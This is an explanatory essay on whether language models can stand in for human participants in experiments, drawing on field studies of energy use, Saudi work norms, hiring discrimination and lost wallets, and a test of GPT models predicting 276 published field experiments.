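# Can language models stand in for human participants in studies of AI persuasion and misuse?

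## What a simulated participant is and what it could replace

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher instructs to answer or act as a person in a study. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and produce a plausible continuation of the text they receive. The researcher describes a person, shows the model what a human participant would see, records the reply, and repeats this until there are enough replies to analyse. Some authors prefer the terms "silicon sample" or "synthetic respondent", and a "digital twin" is a simulated participant built to copy one real individual. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as accurate and verifiable data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects.

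Simulating participants appeals to researchers who study how AI systems persuade, manipulate or help with crime, because their experiments are hard to run on real people. Whether the method can work depends on what an experiment has to measure.

### What an experiment measures

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two or more groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the thing under study, such as a leaflet or a conversation with a chatbot, while the control arm gets nothing or something neutral. Because assignment is random, the arms are similar on average in everything else, including traits nobody recorded. A later difference between them is therefore evidence that the treatment caused it.

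That difference is the treatment effect. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it, and the average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across everyone. Experiments compare groups because no one can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD) so they can compare results from a 0–100 scale with results from a 1–7 scale. One SD is roughly the typical distance of individual answers from their average.

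A survey experiment varies the text or images in a questionnaire and records the answers. A laboratory experiment brings people into a controlled setting, where they might play a game for real money. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, often without their noticing, and usually measures what they do rather than what they say, such as whether they pay a tax bill or go to the gym. A survey question is already text, so a model and a person get much the same stimulus. The stimulus in a field experiment, such as a letter that arrives with other mail on a bad morning, is harder to put into a prompt.

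The link between what participants say and what they do is also weaker in real people than in simulated ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models answer as 59,508 real participants in a climate experiment that spanned 62 countries. Belief in climate change correlated with climate-friendly action at only 0.11 among the people (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. All three models were small and are now dated, but the error is understandable in a system that learns from what people write.

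### From a persona to a result

Take an invented study. A researcher wants to know whether a short article in favour of a tax on sugary drinks raises support for the tax. With people, the researcher would recruit 400 adults, give half of them the article and the other half a piece on gardening, and ask everyone to rate the tax from 0 to 100. The simulated version goes like this:

1. Write the personas. A persona is the description of a person that the model receives, for instance a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. Researchers often take the details from real survey respondents, so that the mix of personas resembles the population.
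2. Add the study materials, meaning the article that belongs to one of the arms.
3. Ask the question in the words that people would see, with the same answer scale.
4. Repeat. A model picks each next word partly by chance, so one prompt can produce different replies. Every persona can also go through both arms, in separate sessions that share no memory.
5. Compare the arms. If average support is 48 after the gardening piece and 55 after the tax article, the simulated treatment effect is 7 points.

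The method goes back to three papers that were circulating by 2023, whose models are now obsolete. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 first-person backstories taken from respondents to American surveys, and coined the term "silicon sample". Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, re-ran classic experiments with simulated people who differed only in title and surname. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. In a later version of that paper, they asked GPT-4, under six political personas, whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The left-leaning personas always called a rise from $15 to $20 unfair, as did 82% of people in the original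 survey. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and still found meaningful gaps between its samples and human ones.

Researchers have to make choices at every step, such as which model to use and how much to include in the persona. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) revisited one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues under different configurations. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tries only one configuration could find either a weak match or a strong one.

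Comparing treatment arms raises a subtler problem, because the treatment can change who the simulated participant is, which cannot happen in a real trial. A persona specifies only some traits, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. The arms then contain different people, so a difference in their outcomes no longer isolates the effect of the coach. To check for this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that no treatment could alter, such as race, and see whether the answers differ between arms. They found signs of these shifts in several major model families.

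In forecasting, the model is not given personas to play. The researcher describes the sugar-tax study and asks the model, as an outside observer, by how many points support will differ between the two groups. The model might reply "about 4", with no individual answers to inspect. Anthis and colleagues describe this as using the model as an expert rather than as a subject. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024), an early test, found that the two approaches differed in accuracy, so a good record in forecasting does not establish that a model simulates participants well. Both approaches are open to leakage, which occurs when a study's results are in the model's training data and the model can recall them instead of predicting them.

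### Four things a simulation might match

The least demanding test is whether the simulation gets the direction of an effect right. If the article raises support by 2 points among people and 7 points among simulated participants, the simulation passes. This test is easy to pass because researchers mostly test treatments they expect to work, so a model that always predicts success will often be right.

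The size of an effect is harder to reproduce, and more useful to anyone deciding whether the effect is worth worrying about. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play respondents in experiments that told people how many others care about climate change. The simulated respondents' beliefs about what others think moved by 0.065 SD, while real respondents' beliefs moved by 0.351 SD, more than five times as much.

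A simulated effect can match the human effect in size even when the model isn't responding to the treatment. Suppose a simulation passes whenever its effect is statistically within 0.20 SD of the human one. Many real effects are small, so always predicting no effect will often pass. Shao and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed on 58, but always predicting no effect also passed on 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence, because a model with no real response to the treatments would have passed on only one or two of them.

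Realistic answers also don't guarantee a realistic effect. Suppose support among people is 48 in the control arm and 55 in the treatment arm, an effect of 7 points. A simulation that gives 50 in both arms is close on each but shows no effect. Another that gives 28 and 35 gets the effect right, even though it is 20 points too low in both arms. Li and Ji found something like this. Their models' errors on individual answers were about the same as those of simple statistical regressions (24 to 26 points against 23 to 24), but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large (about 9 points against 4). When they chose the prompt that best reproduced individual answers in the control group, the error on the effect grew in eight of nine cases.

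The third thing to match is the spread of responses. The table shows how much each reader's support might rise after reading the tax article, for two possible groups of ten people and one group of simulated participants.

| Group | Rise in support, person by person | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in two camps | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21 | 10 | 9.6 |
| People with one extreme case | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 80 | 10 | 23.6 |
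| Simulated participants | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.1 |

All three groups average 10. The two camps form a bimodal distribution, meaning the values cluster in two separate places, and nobody is near the average. The group with the extreme case has a skewed distribution, with a long tail on one side, and one person accounts for four fifths of the total. The simulated group has the right average but would mislead anyone who wanted to know who is at risk. If the numbers were money lost to a fraudster, the simulated row would suggest that many people had each lost a little, while in the skewed row one person lost most of the money.

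Real people's belief changes can fall into two camps. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs turn by turn while a language model argued with them. When they sorted 84 of these records by the shape of the belief change, they found that 44 people had barely changed their beliefs and 40 had changed them a great deal.

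Simulated participants tend to give similar answers. In the snow-shovel study by Horton and colleagues, about half of the combinations of persona and price produced the same answer 100 times out of 100. Aher and colleagues asked simulated members of the public for obscure facts, such as the melting point of aluminium, and with the newer models of the time, most gave exactly the right figure. The method may be partly responsible for this lack of variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a technique in which the model replies in its own words and software converts the reply into a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the technique kept a realistic spread of answers.

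Matching what a particular person does is the hardest test for a simulation. A simulation that did this for everyone, in both arms of a study, would also get the spread of answers and the size and direction of the effect right, but one that gets those right can still be wrong about individuals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a 1–7 scale when the person had answered 5 would score 0.83. The twins averaged 0.75, only slightly above the 0.73 scored by the same model with no information about the person; random answers scored 0.63. The average correlation between twin and human was 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital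 Twins* (2026) reports similar findings for personality questionnaires, where a model can keep its average error low by staying close to how people usually score. Argyle and colleagues never claimed that a model could simulate a specific individual.

### Piloting, supplementing and replacing

How much a simulation needs to get right depends on its use. The least demanding use is piloting, a trial run that improves a study before people take part. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) give a draft questionnaire to 50 personas and read the reasoning that the model produces before each answer. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. Personas who knew little about AI reasoned that they would probably not recognise it and answered "rarely", while those who knew more answered "often". The question had confused exposure to AI-generated content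 with the ability to recognise it. Finding this flaw is useful even if no real person would have answered as the personas did.

A researcher can also use simulated participants to supplement a human sample. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. In the sugar-tax study, the researcher might recruit 200 people, simulate the same 200 along with several thousand others, measure how much the simulated responses differ from the real ones for those 200, and use that difference to correct the results from the large simulated sample. The human data guard against the model's bias, and the simulated data can make the estimate more precise, though the gain may be small if the model predicts people's responses poorly.

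Replacing people altogether is far more demanding, because there must be no leakage and the model's errors must not vary with whatever the study compares. A model that overstates support by 3 points only in the treatment arm makes the estimated effect 3 points too high, whereas the same error in both arms cancels out. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure both conditions held would hardly need the simulation.

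In research on persuasion and misuse, though, the main temptation is to replace human participants. One reason is that simulation is cheaper and faster. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum, and developers release new models faster than anyone can recruit a fresh sample for each. The larger reason is that ethics limits how far researchers may harm people in an experiment. Aher and colleagues simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an authority figure orders participants to give a stranger what they believe are electric shocks. Running that procedure on people is now considered unethical. They also mention experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal, where a bad treatment would lead to deaths.

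What the simulation has to get right also depends on what a study measures. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning. To measure a model's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it uses such techniques, researchers need a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person talking to the system under test. This user has to be realistic enough to draw out the system's normal behaviour. Measuring efficacy, meaning how far the attempts change what people believe or do, is more demanding. It requires a simulated target, the participant whom someone is trying to persuade, manipulate or defraud, who must give way or hold out as a real person would. Studies of misuse often measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than without it. In those studies, the simulated participant has to be as clumsy as a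 real novice.

According to Moore and colleagues, most earlier work measured persuasion in simulated dialogues, typically without checking whether the targets changed their minds as people do. That check requires human data, which is likely to be scarcer for more dangerous experiments.

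## What field experiments found on social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas

Economists have run field experiments for decades, and researchers can check simulations against the results. This section examines social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas because researchers have linked language models' errors on field experiments to these topics. People often predict these results badly too.

### Social norms

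A social norm is a shared idea of what people do, or of what they approve of. Economists often study norms by telling people about their neighbours and measuring how their behaviour changes. Opower, an American company, mails households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, used randomised trials with 600,000 households and estimated that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would.

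The effect varied widely between households. The tenth that had used the most electricity beforehand cut their use by 6.3%, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%. The gap in kilowatt-hours is even wider, because heavy users started from a higher level. The letters tell light users that their neighbours use more, which could lead them to increase their own use. The letters also express approval of low use, but Allcott found that this played an insignificant role in keeping light users from using more.

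*Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) analysed a Minnesota pilot in which the effect of quarterly letters faded between deliveries. According to J-PAL, a research network that summarises randomised trials, households whose letters stopped after two years still saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day compared with the control group. A prompt that shows a model one letter leaves out the earlier letters and the time since the last one.

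Even the results of earlier trials were a poor guide to later ones. By 2015 Opower's programme had been through 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the programme's effects at the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The early sites were unusual because utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up first, and utilities had started with their heaviest users. Few forecasters, human or machine, will have ten trials of the same treatment to work from. Comparisons of water use have also had inconsistent effects. *Social comparisons, household water use, and participation in utility conservation programs* reports three randomised trials, in which household use fell by 5% at two utilities and showed no detectable change at the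 third.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most of the men it surveyed in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, underestimated other men's support for women working. The 500 participants were married, aged 18 to 35, and attended sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a gift card. About three quarters guessed too low, although the average man knew 15 of the other 29.

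The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, and seeing it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low. The researchers phoned the men three to five months later. According to the husbands, about 6% of wives in the control group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% in the treatment group. The study was too small to show whether more wives had started work.

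The survey in a hotel conference room was closer to a laboratory experiment than to a field experiment, even though it ended with a real choice. Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a trial in an ordinary hiring process. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told a random group that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33% of the women who were told this chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the others, and about 26% turned up to do it, compared with 15%.

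In that national survey, 82% of the men supported women working outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who did. A simulated husband could therefore give a realistic opinion and still fail to predict behaviour. If the model instead relied on what Saudis believe about one another, it would repeat the men's mistake. Many men in a further survey said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men were the most mistaken. A model trained on what people write may therefore have had little to learn from.

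The finding also applies only narrowly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimate, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

### Names on job applications

Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used this method to answer newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. According to J-PAL's summary, better résumés with white-sounding names received 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, while better résumés with Black-sounding names brought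 no significant gain, so the gap was wider among better-qualified applicants.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They applied to as many as 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large companies, with each company's jobs all in different US counties. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. In total they sent 83,643 applications and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

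Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other features of the applications, Kline and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. This is much smaller than the 50% gap in the 2004 study, partly because employers in this experiment contacted applicants at nearly three times the 2004 rate, which makes the same gap in points a smaller percentage of the contact rate. The companies were also very large, and such companies may discriminate less.

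So knowing the famous 2004 result could have misled a forecaster. Someone who raised the 23.0% contact rate for Black names by the 50% advantage found in 2004 would have predicted 34.5% for white names, more than nine points too high.

### What the average gap conceals

A gap of 2.1 points could mean that every company discriminates a little, or that a few discriminate a lot and the rest hardly at all. The 2004 study could not show which was true, because it sampled jobs as they appeared in newspapers and did not test the same employers repeatedly. Kline and colleagues designed their study to test each employer many times so that they could distinguish the two.

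The researchers couldn't simply rank companies by their measured gaps, though, because even with several hundred applications per company, chance alone could easily move a measured gap by two points, as much as the average gap itself. The variance of the measured gaps (the square of their SD) is roughly the variance of the true gaps plus the variance due to chance, so the researchers estimated the chance part and subtracted it. The remaining SD between companies was 1.9 points. They then estimated the shape of the distribution of true gaps and found a long tail of companies that favoured white applicants by more than five points.

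The next table shows the average gaps implied by that distribution. The shares for the top and bottom fifths come from Kline and colleagues. The other figures are calculated from the 2.1-point average, assuming for simplicity that each company received the same number of applications. A "lost contact" is one that a Black applicant would have received if employers had treated the names alike.

| Companies, ranked by size of gap | Share of all lost contacts | Average gap in points |
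|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 46% | about 4.8 |
| Middle three fifths | about 50% | about 1.7 |
| Bottom fifth | under 5% | about 0.5 or less |

The figure for the top fifth, for example, is 46% of 2.1, divided by 20%, the share of companies that account for it. A Black applicant would lose nearly five contacts per 100 applications to companies in the top fifth, and at most about one per 200 applications to companies in the bottom fifth.

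In a skewed distribution the typical case also lies below the average, because the tail pulls the average up. Kline and colleagues report that a standard skewed curve, the log-normal, fits their estimates closely. On that curve, given their average and standard deviation, the middle-ranked company would have a gap of about 1.5 points. By their best estimates, only 46 of the 108 companies were above average. The most extreme company, in the car sales and servicing sector, had a measured gap of 9.5 points, or about 8.4 after allowing for chance.

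Kline and colleagues could name 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants while expecting to be wrong about only one or so. Those 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. A regulator could investigate them, but would have no company to single out in a simulation where every hiring manager showed the same slight preference for white names.

Discrimination may also be concentrated among certain managers. Kline and colleagues could establish only that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of individual jobs, so their results don't show whether a few managers or most of them were responsible.

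Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, so a forecast of no average effect would have been right. But the effect of gender varied more between companies than the effect of race did, with an SD of 2.7 points, because some companies favored men and others favored women. Clothing shops contacted applicants with male names 6.1 points less often than those with female names, while two wholesalers of durable goods contacted women 3.4 points less often than men.

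Industry was the main predictor of a company's racial gap, explaining about half of the variation. Other features, such as whether the company called applicants back from a central office, also helped predict the gap, but location mattered surprisingly little. Researchers who write personas tend to supply a person's age, sex, politics and place of residence, so a hiring manager built from those details would lack the information that best predicted the gaps. The companies' own earlier behaviour was also predictive, as estimates based on the first three waves of applications had a correlation of 0.7 with the gaps in the last two.

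### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), the best-known field experiment on an ethical dilemma, tested whether people are more likely to keep a lost wallet when it contains more money. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, an assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, said they had found the wallet in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent card cases, so the employee could see the contents: business cards with the owner's email address, a shopping list, a key, and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

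Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of the wallets with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries and was not significantly lower in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose again.

Several obvious explanations for the pattern did not fit the data. Security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to it, which counts against fear of getting caught. Employees weren't reporting the wallet and keeping the cash, since the wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money. People in surveys also didn't expect a bigger reward for returning more. Cohn and colleagues favor the explanation that people care about the owner and dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping more money feels more like theft. As evidence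 of concern for the owner, a wallet with a key, which is valuable only to the owner, was 9.2 percentage points more likely to be returned than one without.

Before revealing these results, the researchers asked 299 members of the public and 279 top academic economists to predict the American reporting rates. The table compares their average predictions with the actual rates for the three countries combined.

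| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate (US, Britain and Poland) | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Prediction by the public (US) | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Prediction by economists (US) | 69% | 69% | 66% |

The levels aren't strictly comparable, because the countries differ, but rates rose with the amount of money in all three. The public had wrongly predicted a steep fall, and economists a slight one. Among the public, 64% expected honesty to decline and 18% expected it to increase, compared with 49% and 29% of economists. Further questions suggested that the public had overestimated how selfish other people are.

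People's answers about themselves were more informative than their predictions about others. Cohn and colleagues asked survey respondents to imagine receiving one of the wallets and to rate how much keeping it would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money, in line with what the employees did. Predicting other people's behaviour resembles forecasting with a language model, while imagining oneself in the situation is closer to simulation. The wallet study therefore gives a weak reason to think simulation could work where forecasting fails. It is weak because the researchers asked about feelings, not about whether respondents would return the wallet, and they warn that survey answers don't always carry over to real behaviour.

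Survey answers can also track conduct across countries. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues found in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* that answers to standard questions about trust and morality correlated strongly with how often each country's citizens reported the wallets. This is useful because reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%. But the correlation concerns levels of honesty, so a researcher could rank all 40 countries correctly and still wrongly expect money to make people less honest.

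### How well people forecast experiments

The wallet study is weak evidence that nobody can predict field experiments, because it is one study and is famous partly because it surprised people. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite forecasts of its results, provides a broader record. Researchers have used it to request forecasts about a programme that tells workers about attractive occupations, and about how much a tax exemption on food would change prices in Papua New Guinea.

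In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts in total. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast for a study was quite informative about its actual effect, as studies with higher forecasts generally had larger effects.

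If forecasters reliably exaggerate effects, a reader can correct for this by shrinking their forecasts towards zero. For example, if effects have typically been 60% of what people predicted (an invented figure), a forecast of 5 points becomes 3, and the ordering of the studies stays the same. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend adjusting forecasts in this way and giving more weight to forecasters with good records.

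Credentials were a poor way to identify accurate forecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A small group did consistently well across studies. The finding about expertise matters for language models because knowing the literature on a topic is the advantage one would most expect them to have.

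Averaging forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that most people share. In the wallet experiment, the average of 299 guesses got the direction of the effect wrong, as did most of the individual guesses. Asking one language model the same question 299 times carries the same risk, probably in a worse form, because all the answers come from a single system.

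### Published effects and typical effects

People may expect too much from treatments partly because they read journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes to how officials present a choice or a message, such as rewording a reminder letter. One set came from academic journals. The other came from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that run such trials for government agencies. It included all 126 trials the two units had run, covering 23 million people.

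The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, but by only 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

A hypothetical example shows how much publishing only significant results can inflate the average effect. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.5 points, and many teams test it in small trials whose estimates typically miss the truth by about 3 points in either direction. By the usual standard, an increase is statistically significant only if the estimate reaches about 5.9 points, which roughly 7% of the trials will do by luck. If journals publish only those trials, the published average will be about 7 points, nearly five times the true effect, even if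 every team is honest. The inflation is much smaller in large trials. If the typical error is only half a point, most trials reach significance, and the published average is about 1.6 points.

Forecasters seem to have believed the inflated estimates. In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the nudge units' results, and most predicted effects that were too large. However, people who worked on nudges for a living made almost perfectly calibrated predictions. This is slightly at odds with the finding that expertise doesn't help. A likely explanation is that nudge practitioners see the trials that fail, whereas academic specialists mostly see those that reached a journal.

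A language model learns mostly from public material, so its position is closer to the academic's. It may well predict effects as large as those published in journals, and it would then score well on a test made up of journal articles, but it could still be badly wrong about the effect of an ordinary government letter. Someone planning an experiment needs to know what usually happens when people try an idea, including all the times when it has almost no effect.

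### Famous studies as tests of a language model

The studies described above are among the worst available tests of a language model, because their results are probably in its training data. They would otherwise be natural choices, since they are large, careful and surprising, and the wallet study also includes human predictions to compare with the model's.

This problem, called leakage, extends far beyond the original articles when studies are well known. Marginal Revolution's *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), a post on a widely read economics blog, reproduced the abstract of the wallet study, including the findings that citizens were more likely to return wallets with more money and that economists had failed to predict this. Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) retells the 2004 callback study for a general audience, including the names and the 50% figure.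 A model that has seen such pages can correctly answer "what happens when there is more money in the wallet?" without any understanding of honesty.

Asking a model for an explanation doesn't solve this. The blog's author said the result seemed intuitive, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. A model can likewise give a fluent account of theft aversion, because the explanation was published with the result.

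A model simulating a participant may recognise a published field experiment from the scenario alone. If a simulated hotel receptionist receives a wallet with a key, a shopping list and three business cards, then emails the owner, the model may be following the published finding instead of the persona. The same problem arises when a simulated employer chooses between Emily and Lakisha, and developers may also have trained the model not to treat the two differently.

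Using famous studies also distorts the comparison between models and people. Studies often become famous because their results were unexpected, so a set of famous studies will contain more results that people guessed wrong than a random set would. The human forecasters guessed without knowing the results, while the model may have seen them many times. A model could therefore predict the wallet study's results better than 279 economists did and still be no better than they are at predicting next year's experiments.

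A researcher can partly guard against memorized answers by changing the sum of money, moving the scene to a country outside the original 40, or asking about something the summaries leave out, such as the effect of the key. But the full article is also public, so the model may have been trained on it, and altered versions have no human result to compare with unless someone runs the experiment. Results that appeared only after the model's training ended are a better test.

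Failures on famous studies are easier to interpret than successes. If a model was almost certainly trained on accounts of the wallet experiment, but its simulated receptionists still keep the larger sums, leakage can't explain the error.

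## Language models tested on 276 published field experiments

A test based on one or two famous studies is too small to show where a model goes wrong. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested three OpenAI models on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. The best, GPT-4o, picked the true conclusion 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All three models are now old, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The study is still worth a close look because GPT-4o was almost always right on some conclusions and almost always wrong on others, and the researchers attributed the failures to sensitive topics.

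The models forecast results by choosing between statements about what an experiment found. They did not play the taxpayers or job applicants in it, and they did not have to estimate the size of any effect. A score of 78% therefore does not directly measure how well models simulate participants.

### How the test worked

Chen and colleagues began with 6,544 papers published between 2000 and 2024 that contained keywords related to field experiments. They had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, judge whether each paper reported a field experiment, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. That left 319 papers. Claude then filled in a form for each one with the experiment's goal, treatments, outcomes, participants, duration and procedure, and listed the paper's main conclusions.

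This produced 1,638 conclusions. The researchers checked them by hand and discarded 377 (23%) that were incomprehensible or absent from the original paper. The remaining 1,261 came from 276 papers. The researchers also removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income".

For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives. For example, when the conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two have no relationship. This method works poorly when the true finding is that a treatment had no effect, because the "no relationship" version would then be true. Chen and colleagues checked the alternatives by hand and reported no problems.

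The OpenAI model received the description of the experiment and the three statements in shuffled order. In the basic version of the test it had to choose at once. In the other version it first named the elements of the experiment that should decide the matter and then chose, a technique that researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers put each question to the model 20 times, and the accuracy for a conclusion is the share of those attempts that were right. The averages across all 1,261 conclusions were:

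| Model | Immediate choice | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

### Almost always right or almost always wrong

GPT-4o's average score was 78%, but few of its scores on individual conclusions were near that average. It was right in nearly every attempt on about 71% of the conclusions and wrong in nearly every attempt on about 18%. Only about 11% fell in between. Chen and colleagues call the distribution skewed, but it is bimodal, with peaks at both ends.

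These three groups give an average of about 78% if we count the first as always right and the second as always wrong, and assume the model was right 64% of the time on the rest: 0.71 × 100 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.11 × 64 ≈ 78.

The U shape describes the model's accuracy scores across experiments, not how participants behaved, so it doesn't mean that participants split into two groups. An experiment in which every participant responded the same way could fall at either end of the U, depending on whether the model correctly predicted the direction of the effect.

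A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will produce a U, because each of its scores must be 0% or 100%, whatever the experiments are about. If it gets 78% of the questions right, the chart will have one bar at each end and nothing between them. Older models often behaved nearly like this. When Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, repeatedly put psychology questions to GPT-3.5, they had to abandon the analysis of six studies because the model's answers hardly varied. People disagree a great deal on the topics of those questions, which included political orientation and moral philosophy. The U may therefore need no special explanation, but there is still a need to explain why the model got particular conclusions wrong.

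Repeated sampling can't correct errors of this sort. Two hypothetical models that both average 78% illustrate why. The first has a 78% chance of being right on each conclusion, and its mistakes are random. The majority answer from 20 samples would be right more than 99% of the time. The second has GPT-4o's pattern. Majority voting can only help with the 11% of conclusions in the middle, so it could raise the score to 82% at most, and the remaining 18% would stay wrong however many samples were taken.

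Chen and colleagues compared 10, 20 and 30 attempts and found no real difference in accuracy. But they averaged the attempts instead of taking a majority vote, and more attempts make an average steadier without pushing it up or down. Their comparison shows that 20 attempts are enough to measure accuracy, and the result would have been much the same for either of the imaginary models.

A researcher planning a new experiment also can't tell which end of the U it belongs to, and agreement among the model's 20 answers may not help. If GPT-4o was as unanimous when wrong as when right, about 89% of conclusions would get near-unanimous answers, and 80% of those (71 out of 89) would be right. That is barely better than the overall average, so agreement between runs would be almost useless as a sign of accuracy.

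### What 78% should be compared with

Random guessing is a weak baseline. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no reasoning step, scored 61%, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The "no relationship" statement is probably rarely correct, given what researchers choose to test and journals choose to publish, so someone who always ruled it out would be choosing between two options instead of three.

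A more informative baseline would always predict the intuitive direction, for example, that training raises income, reminders raise attendance and fines reduce offending. Chen and colleagues do not report such a baseline. If 75% of published conclusions run the intuitive way (an invented figure), it would score 75% without any knowledge of the experiments, and GPT-4o's advantage would shrink to three points. The true figure could be much lower, which would make GPT-4o's advantage larger. But there is some reason to expect a high figure, because Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found relatively few unfavourable effects in a recent set of economics studies.

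Always choosing the most intuitive statement would also produce a perfect U, because it would be right every time on results that match common sense and wrong every time on the rest. GPT-4o's pattern is what one would see if the model consistently applied common sense and the economists had sometimes found something surprising. A good test would be to ask people which of the three statements seems most natural, without showing them any results, and then measure the model's accuracy on the surprising conclusions alone.

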